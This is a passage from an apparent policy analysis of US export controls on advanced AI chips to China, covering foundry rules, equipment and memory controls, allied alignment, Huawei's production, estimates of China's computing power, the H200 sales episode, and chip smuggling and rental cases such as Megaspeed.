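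BIS could deter such designs by keeping its limits vague or by controlling individual chips as they appear, as it did with the H20. Either approach would make it harder for companies to plan, and they might spend years and large sums on a product before learning that it is illegal to sell.

### How American law applies to a factory in Taiwan

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's chips. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China never enters the United States, so an ordinary export law would not apply to it. BIS covers such sales with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to some goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools.

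Under the version for advanced chips, a factory needs an American licence if three conditions are met. First, the chip must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Second, the chip must meet the performance thresholds. Third, the rule must cover the destination or customer. BIS can control most advanced chips this way because, by its own account, it is extremely difficult to exceed the thresholds without American technology.

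The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the foreign direct product rule to only some of the goods made abroad with American tools. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that each version of the rule covers a particular combination of products, destinations, users or uses. In October 2022, BIS added one version for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, and widened a third for companies on the Entity List.

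American inspectors have no general authority to search a Taiwanese factory. The rule has force there because TSMC relies on American equipment, software and customers, and could lose access to them if it defied BIS.

A foundry such as TSMC makes chips that other companies design and may not know how powerful a finished product will be. A customer can understate a chip's speed, or order modest dies and have another company package several together. Some contracts forbid the foundry from analysing the confidential design file. In 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the thresholds.

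The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), as first published in January 2025, reversed the burden of proof. Foundries must now presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre or finer process is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if a designer that BIS trusts vouches for the chip's performance, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

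The foundry can check the manufacturing process and determine the transistor count with the packaging company, so the control depends less on what the customer claims. The change also burdens honest designers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the November 2026 rule. Those without individual approval from BIS therefore face immediate disruption.

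In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### Why equipment and memory matter as much as chips

A control on chips alone gives China a stronger reason to make its own. BIS recognised in 2022 that China could also obtain advanced chips by producing them, and it restricted chips and the machines used to make them in the same rule. Blocking the sale of a machine has a larger effect than blocking the sale of a chip, because the machine would have made chips for many years. But equipment controls do little about machines already installed.

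Many of these machines can make chips for phones and cars as well as for AI. BIS therefore lists some machines outright and controls others depending on whether the factory that will use them makes "advanced-node" chips. Logic chips are advanced-node if they are made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or less, or have non-planar transistors (Holland & Knight, 2024). Memory chips have separate criteria, such as 128 layers or more for the flash memory used in storage.

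The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly widened these controls. From October 2022, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required American citizens and companies to obtain a licence before supporting the production of certain chips in China, because a factory needs engineers as well as machines. A year later, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended the controls to more machines. Chinese companies were also trying to build their own equipment, and BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) made clear that exporters need a licence for parts that will go into it.

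In December 2024, BIS added more machines to its controls and created two more foreign direct product rules for equipment and related goods. It also said that a software key, the code that unlocks a program or machine, has the same classification as the product it unlocks. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its effort to build its own chip industry. BIS acknowledged that controls tailored to spare ordinary commerce are more complex than broad ones. To make compliance easier, it named many Chinese factories and toolmakers on the Entity List.

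The December 2024 rule also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. A Chinese company that designs a good processor and finds a factory to make it still needs HBM, because a fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double.

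BIS controls HBM with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that covers 100 square millimetres exceeds that limit if its bandwidth is above 200 gigabytes per second, and current stacks are several times faster. The limit does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, because BIS classifies the combined product by its processing power.

### What the allies have to do

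The United States cannot maintain these controls alone. If a Japanese company sells a Chinese factory an etching machine that an American company is barred from selling, the American company loses the business and the factory still gets the machine.

The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. ASML has never shipped one to China, but it sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines there, which Chinese factories can use to make fairly advanced chips. The Dutch government has controlled some DUV exports since 2023. For the American policy to work, it would have to restrict more of these machines, along with repairs and spare parts. Japan, home to the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, has controlled 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. It would have to keep its list consistent with the American one and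 restrict servicing too.

Taiwan's main task is to keep TSMC from producing advanced chips for Chinese designers who hide behind intermediaries. In June 2025, Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, on its own export control list. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM, so the control on memory depends on both companies withholding it from China. South Korean toolmakers also have to refuse orders that American, Dutch and Japanese companies turn down.

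Some members of Congress want to compel this alignment. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give American officials 150 days to persuade allied countries that produce the equipment to align their controls. Under the bill as introduced, the officials would ask those countries to block sales of critical machines to anywhere in China, and to refuse equipment and servicing to specified Chinese factories. The critical machines include every immersion DUV machine, the most advanced kind of DUV machine. Factories in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt.

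If an ally had not complied by the deadline, the United States would impose the controls on that country's exports itself. Officials could postpone this once, by up to 90 days. Under the bill, the United States would claim jurisdiction over foreign equipment with any controlled American content. It would also cover equipment containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, which could include almost any modern machine. The United States could lift its controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones, and the law would expire after five years.

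Senator Kim's office presents the MATCH Act as a way to hold American and allied companies to the same rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that the Dutch government objects to the bill applying to ASML's sales in China. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the Dutch consider export control a national decision and prefer to judge sales case by case. They also fear that the bill would speed up China's efforts to build its own equipment.

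Restricting the servicing of chipmaking machines may matter more than restricting new sales. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for three years of expansion, which weakens any new ban on sales. But over 300 ASML machines operate in China, and without maintenance, the factories using them would start to produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months. ASML's finance chief estimated that a complete servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15%.

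The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2026 (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They had softened the ban on servicing restricted machines to a licence requirement. If officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, the requirement would have nearly the same effect as the ban, but a lenient policy would keep the stockpiled machines running.

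### What BIS can enforce and what it cannot see

Chip controls work best against open sales in bulk. Nvidia and ASML are large, publicly traded companies that cannot hide a billion-dollar order, and they would risk far more than one customer's business by breaking the rules. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of the sale. Exporters must keep records for five years, so investigators can reconstruct a transaction years later. Buyers who turn to intermediaries must pay them for taking these risks, so even the chips that get through cost more.

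BIS decides whether to license an export before the chip leaves, based on what the applicant and the buyer have declared. An H100 does not automatically report its location to BIS after delivery. Unless officials visit the buyer, receive a tip or find a discrepancy in the records, they will not know that someone has moved the chip to another country or rented it to a forbidden customer. In January 2025 BIS said its controls were effective but had "not entirely prevented" diversion. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders also agreed to attach to the defence bill, would require exported chips to include a means of tracking their location or checking inventory.

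BIS is a small agency for this work. In the 2024 fiscal year it had fewer than 600 staff and about $191 million from Congress to cover all dual-use products, including AI chips. Its workload has grown since. BIS expected the foundry rule of January 2025 alone to bring 375 more licence applications a year, along with some 1,700 reports and other submissions to BIS or to companies in the supply chain. The November 2026 rule added new destinations and a duty to judge who uses foreign data centres. If BIS is short of staff, lawful buyers wait longer for licences and fewer officials can check where the chips went.

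## Whether denying chips holds back AI capability

The case for denying China advanced chips rests on four premises: leading AI systems need very large amounts of computing power, China cannot make enough good chips to provide it, Chinese developers cannot make up the shortfall by using their chips more efficiently, and the resulting lag is long enough to matter. The evidence is strongest on chip production and weakest on whether the lag matters.

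### How much computing power a leading model needs

McGuire makes the fullest case for denying China chips in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). He reports that the computing power used in leading training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so hardware is the only American advantage.

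Critics reply that this view is out of date. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and design, without using much more computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion weights. Thanks to careful selection of its training data, it matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer weights.

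But as Pilz and colleagues explained, more efficient training does not necessarily erode a lead. Finding the improvements also takes chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimates that the final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing power needed to develop a model. The rest is used to test designs and data, train small experimental versions, and carry out the later stages of training.

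Those later stages, called post-training, may weaken the controls more than efficiency does. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training rises from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while initial training falls from 67% to 7%. Much of post-training consists of running the model repeatedly and scoring its answers, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is eight to ten times as fast as a Huawei chip at training large models, but only about three times as fast as Huawei's newest at running them. Developers still need enormous computing power, but more of it now goes to work where Chinese chips are less far behind.

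### What Huawei can make

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Multiplying the number of each chip by its rated speed gives the equivalent of 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei would thus produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

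A year earlier, McGuire had estimated similar shares for 2026, with under 3% in his median case and about 4% if Huawei made twice as many chips. The agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates rely on the companies' published specifications. McGuire also underestimated production. He chose 800,000 chips in 2025 as a deliberately aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, but Epoch now thinks Huawei made about that many.

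Many of those chips contained foreign parts, which is the main reason to doubt that Huawei can keep up the pace. Epoch bases its 2026 figure of 1.5 million chips on the supply of memory. Half of those chips use a slower type of memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 use Samsung HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in afterwards, and 80,000 use other smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 use HBM made in China. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

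If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, the chips it produced in 2026 would have roughly a 200th of the total computing power of Nvidia's. According to Epoch, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte. By 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in HBM to fall to 11 times, as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands, and its advantage in computing per gigabyte to rise to 9 times, which would leave Nvidia about 100 times ahead overall. Huawei's chips fall further behind because SMIC, which makes them, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting.

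SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives the best reason to think China could do better. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But a die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to work as an AI chip. According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis itself thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025, but that a shortage of HBM would limit it to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips.

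Huawei also compensates for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips, and Huawei plans systems of 8,192. Epoch considers Huawei most competitive in this area. But distant chips in such a system share congested connections, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well the system works. Cheap electricity also helps, since China generates about twice as much as the United States, but Qian points out that power cannot replace missing chips and memory.

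Whether chip controls would work in 2030 depends on their aim. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch estimates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year. This is at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so the United States would keep a large lead. But Huawei's output would also be about equal to the whole world's AI computing power in Stanford HAI's 2026 index, which counted 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A policy meant to stop China from ever training a model as capable as today's best would therefore fail in that scenario.

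### How much computing power China has

Chinese developers also use imported, smuggled and rented chips, so Huawei's output understates what they have. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up chips from every source. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, did a similar count in October 2026, reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

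| Estimate | What it counts | Result for China |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip imports, October 2026 | Computing power delivered since 2022, by country, from customs and production data | About 10% of the world total (United States: 72%) |
| Epoch AI, chip owners, April 2026 | Leading chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones | Just over 5% of the world total |
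| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese chips and rented chips | 2.8 million H100-equivalents |
| ServerNews, on the Institute for Progress, October 2026 | The same four sources | 4.6 million H100-equivalents, rising to 8.8 million in 2027 |

ChinaTalk's analyst is confident only that his estimate is right within an order of magnitude. In a companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a colleague working independently reached almost the same total by starting from demand. He estimated that China's known AI workloads need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that 20% of the country's chips are in use at any moment. The total would be 5.6 million if 10% were in use and 1.9 million if 30% were. He considers that whole range plausible, so the two totals may match by luck.

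The growth in the United States' share of the world's new AI computing power is clearer than the share's exact size. According to Epoch figures in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, the United States received 60 to 63% each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

China's chips are also less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and cooling equipment that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% as many as the largest American site, Colossus 2.

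### DeepSeek and the limits of efficiency

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and said that training had cost about $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Chatham House treats DeepSeek as evidence that clever engineering can get around a shortage of chips, while McGuire cites it as evidence that the shortage hurts.

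The $6 million covered only the final training run, not the research before it. Matching an existing model also costs less than building the first one. DeepSeek's engineers did get unusually high performance from their chips, so the export controls probably raised their costs by less than policymakers had hoped. But DeepSeek published many of its methods, and American developers could use them on far larger clusters.

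According to McGuire, DeepSeek's staff have repeatedly named computing power as their main constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 question session with investors, the founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models but too generous for training them. He estimates that 16,000 of the Huawei chips could serve DeepSeek's current customers and do much of its post-training.

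None of this establishes that DeepSeek did the initial training of its V4 model on Huawei chips. DeepSeek had tried to do so with an earlier model, R2. Huawei sent engineers to help, but Epoch AI reports that they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, offers better evidence that Chinese chips are good enough for training. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 of them. LongCat uses only about 48 billion weights for each token, the short piece of text that a model processes at one time. Cunningham estimates the training computation with a standard rule of thumb:

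6 × active weights × training tokens = 6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ operations

At that size, the run would have taken about 33 days on chips similar to Huawei's older Ascend 910B. Cunningham considers Meituan's account technically feasible, though nobody outside the company can confirm it. LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is well below the leading models.

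Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, is stronger than Meituan's model and probably took a little over twice as much computation to train, if Moonshot used as much training data as Meituan. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could train it in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while 50,000 GB300s would need about five. So a Chinese company could probably train such a model on Chinese chips, but more slowly and at greater expense.

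Leading Chinese companies seem to avoid relying on efficiency in place of good chips when they have a choice. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found numerical traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Chinese companies can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them. If DePue is right, these models suggest that companies are getting around the controls, and they are poor evidence that efficiency can replace good chips, because their developers had good chips.

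### How far behind Chinese models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so a change of two or three months after any one release means little. The Institute for Progress puts the current gap at about six and a half months, but its figure also comes from Epoch's index and so isn't independent evidence.

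Other measures make the gap look smaller. On Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The Next Web (2026) describes this as a lead of less than three percentage points. Abiri (2025) uses the same kind of figure in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which reports that the gap fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Percentages of an Arena score mean very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap without changing anything else. A 39-point lead on this type of scale means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. They are also judging ordinary conversations, in which two very good models can be hard to tell apart even if one is much better at research or hacking.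 Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, mentions a joint American and British assessment that found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training. Heffernan reports the institute's calculation that this ratio alone would give a lead of about 13 months. The result is roughly the same if computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, as Stanford HAI finds it does worldwide, and algorithms become four times as efficient each year. The institute attributes the shorter lead of seven months to distillation from American models.

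Distillation probably explains some of it, but the institute calculated distillation's share by subtraction, so the remainder could include other factors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists several ways knowledge may spread from richer developers to poorer ones. Researchers gossip and change jobs, outsiders reconstruct methods from public information, and the news that something is possible encourages others to try it. The ratio of 16 is also uncertain. Epoch's figures for deliveries since 2022 imply a ratio of about seven, though they cover all AI computing power, not only training.

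### Whether a lag of that size matters

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which quotes him, says that people should expect whatever worries them about today's most capable American model from a Chinese one in about half a year. Half a year is enough time to patch important software before a rival can attack it with a comparable model, but not enough to secure a power grid.

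Another reason some people want the lead is that it could let democracies slow their own AI development without falling behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that they can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer, and she got the impression from the policies that a larger lead was always considered better. If no lead is ever enough, having one will not give anyone the confidence to slow down.

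Abiri objects that AI capabilities spread too fast for any lead to last. But he is arguing against countries giving up safety rules to get ahead, which chip controls do not require. His evidence is also more about how fast a given capability spreads than about who leads at the frontier, where the United States has stayed ahead for over three years on Epoch's index.

Chatham House also objects that the benefits of AI go to whoever gets it into use across the economy, and that smaller models are often enough for that. But serving models to hundreds of millions of people also takes chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as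 the whole Chinese AI industry. The controls may therefore do more to limit how widely Chinese companies can offer their models than how good the best one is, an effect that test scores don't measure.

### The H200 as a test

In December 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which should have shown how a larger supply of chips affects AI capability there. Washington had required a licence for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 but later approved sales. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from AI chips in China. In August 2025, Chinese regulators advised state-backed buyers against the H20, and many cancelled their contracts.

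Nvidia also wanted to sell the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chip, but the White House refused in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*, the Institute for Progress had calculated that the B30A would be more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip. A month later, President Trump said he would allow sales of the older H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power and 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A.

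The January 2026 rule, which opened these sales to case-by-case review, required more than laboratory tests. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the other conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States, or reduce the supply to those customers. Chinese buyers had to screen their own users. The chips also had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on arrival.

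Supporters argued that selling the H200 to China would keep it dependent on American chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials expected the sales to slow China's efforts to make its own chips, while the newest American ones stayed out of reach. The sales could have this effect because much of Nvidia's strength is in CUDA, its programming software, which improved as demanding customers found its faults. When controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, those developers help Huawei improve its software in the same way.

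Opponents of the sales answered that each H200 would add to China's computing power without displacing a Chinese chip. Huawei cannot meet domestic demand, so it would still sell every chip it made. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* concludes that exports would probably do little to slow China's own industry. McGuire considered a case where Nvidia sold three million H200s in 2026. By Epoch's estimate, those chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year, counting each H200 as one H100 because their rated speeds are about the same. The Institute for Progress calculated that Chinese companies could use H200s to match leading American supercomputers for about 50% more money. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a control that raises costs by half would delay a developer by about four months.

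Washington approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing kept most of the chips out of China. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Chinese import approval. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters account in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping the chips to China, but gave no reason.

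The figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, far less than an H200 costs. Either the chip count is too high, or most of the chips in Hong Kong were counted as sales in other quarters or have not been counted yet.

McGuire thought China's rejection of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That explanation weakened when Washington offered a much better chip and Beijing still held back most of the supply. Chinese officials seem to have taken the prospect of dependence on American chips as seriously as the American supporters of the sales did, and to have accepted a shortage to avoid it. Yet they let several large companies have about 10,000 chips each, which suggests they also accept the opponents' point about computing power.

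Too few H200 chips got through to show whether large sales would have closed the gap or slowed Huawei. The episode also makes the 2026 shortage harder to interpret because, if the Reuters figure is right, China itself kept chips equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's annual output out of use in Hong Kong.

### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. A seven-month gap might mean that the controls failed, because China has stayed close despite them, or equally that they worked, because Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up or taken the lead. A wide gap would be just as ambiguous, since China might have been far behind anyway.

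Comparing the years before and after the controls does not show whether they held back Chinese AI. The first chip controls date from October 2022, and Epoch's record of how far Chinese models trail starts only in 2023. According to The Next Web, Chinese models trailed by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major tests in May 2023 and have come much closer since. This is weak evidence against the controls, because Chinese companies had only just begun to build large chatbots and could still legally buy the A800 and H800 for months afterwards. McGuire also reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, which the controls were supposed to prevent. Models released up to 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what a developer can do when it really lacks good chips and memory.

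The behaviour of Chinese companies is indirect evidence. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia after its trouble with Huawei's chips. When the United States restricted rented computing power in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Such remarks can be self-serving, since a company that is behind would rather blame its chips than its engineers, so buying decisions are stronger evidence. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) adds that Chinese companies have to divide scarce resources between better models now and independence from American suppliers later, a burden that model scores do not capture. RAND still expected China to remain at least a close second.

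A better test should come after 2026, as the stockpiled memory runs out and the American share of new computing power grows. If chip shortages hold back China's best models, the gap should widen beyond seven months, unless Chinese developers find more chips abroad or copy more from American models. If they do neither and the gap stays the same, it will be much harder to defend the claim that efficiency cannot make up for missing chips.

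## Smuggled chips and rented computing power

A Chinese developer that cannot lawfully buy the best American chips can buy smuggled ones or rent chips in another country. Smuggling, a form of diversion, breaks American law. Typically, a company in a third country orders servers, names itself or a local customer as the user, and sends the servers on to China. In a rental, the chips stay where the seller delivered them.

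Renting was largely lawful until November 2026. BIS had advised cloud companies that supplying computing power fell outside its regulations because, according to WilmerHale, the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 BIS began to require licences for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not mention renting. In June 2026 BIS confirmed that this requirement applied worldwide. It added that legitimate data centre operators could keep using chips they already had, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore apparently rent H100s from a nearby data centre, although it needed a licence to buy one.

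Lawyers writing in the National Law Review wonder why anyone would smuggle chips into China when renting them abroad seemed legal. If renting did reduce demand for smuggled chips, restricting rentals will push some of that demand back to smugglers.

### Estimates and prosecutions

Estimates of smuggling are very rough. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. Its researchers had to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals. The range runs from too few chips to fill a cluster the size of the one Meituan says it used for LongCat 2.0 to enough for several clusters of that size.

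The largest known breach of the controls was TSMC's production of Ascend dies for Huawei. McGuire says TSMC illicitly made nearly three million of them. That is far more than the number of smuggled chips in any of these estimates, though each die is much weaker than an H100.

Court cases give firmer numbers, but only for smugglers who were caught. The owner of a Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 and faced up to ten years in prison. American prosecutors said he and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million.

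In a larger American case in March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other people with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, which had bought about $2.5 billion of them. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself. If the allegations are true, this one network handled more than ten times as much hardware as the Houston network, and the lower estimates of smuggling are hard to believe.

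### How much computing power China rents

The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that remote access would supply about 24% of China's AI computing power by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* cites these figures from Deutsche Welle and adds that about three-quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia.

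Rentals make up 24% of the institute's total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents for China, or about 1.1 million. The forecast implies that rented capacity would more than double in a year, to about 2.7 million in 2027. The percentage depends on the institute's counts of legally imported, smuggled and Chinese-made chips. If the institute has counted too many smuggled chips, for example, the true rented share is higher than 24%. The institute made the forecast before BIS restricted rentals, so the 2027 figure is best read as what might have happened without the new rule.

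Some of this computing power probably went into China's leading models. Will DePue found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, according to Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. But such traces can at most identify the type of chip, so they do not prove smuggling. A model trained on smuggled chips in China would show the same traces as one trained on rented chips in Malaysia, although only the first would clearly have involved a crime.

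### The Megaspeed case

A dispute over Megaspeed International, a data centre company based in Singapore, involves both routes. The company rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. American authorities are also investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. The rentals may have been lawful when Megaspeed made them, but diverting chips would have been illegal throughout.

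ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports a timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published in November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore says it has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have continued elsewhere. Malaysia is examining whether anyone re-exported chips from its territory.

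None of these governments has announced proof of diversion. Nvidia told reporters in October 2025 that it had made its own inquiries and seen no reason to believe that chips had been diverted. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia having stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier, unless it stopped as a precaution.

The case also divided the American government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faced criticism because his department had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If that is the reason, BIS may have had enough evidence to act but been stopped for diplomatic reasons, and more inspectors would not have helped.

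Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November. *The New York Times* had reported that he had a close relationship with Alice Huang (no relation) and that American intelligence agencies had concluded she was passing information to Beijing. Beijing denies that she is a spy, according to the Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*. Nvidia opened an internal review, saying it had "no reason to believe" that national security or its own secrets had been compromised. Jensen Huang promised to cooperate and said he was committed to supporting national security, according to ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*.

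His resignation is weak evidence about the chips. It came a day after reports of a separate relationship with an Nvidia executive, and Nvidia's announcement mentioned neither relationship. Nobody has shown that he helped Megaspeed get chips it should not have had.

### Whether a seller can be an enforcer

Under export controls, sellers must do much of the enforcement. Nvidia knows who orders its chips, who services them and which customers suddenly want far more than their business needs. It can also act faster than a government. According to the official timeline, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and BIS had still not put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months later.

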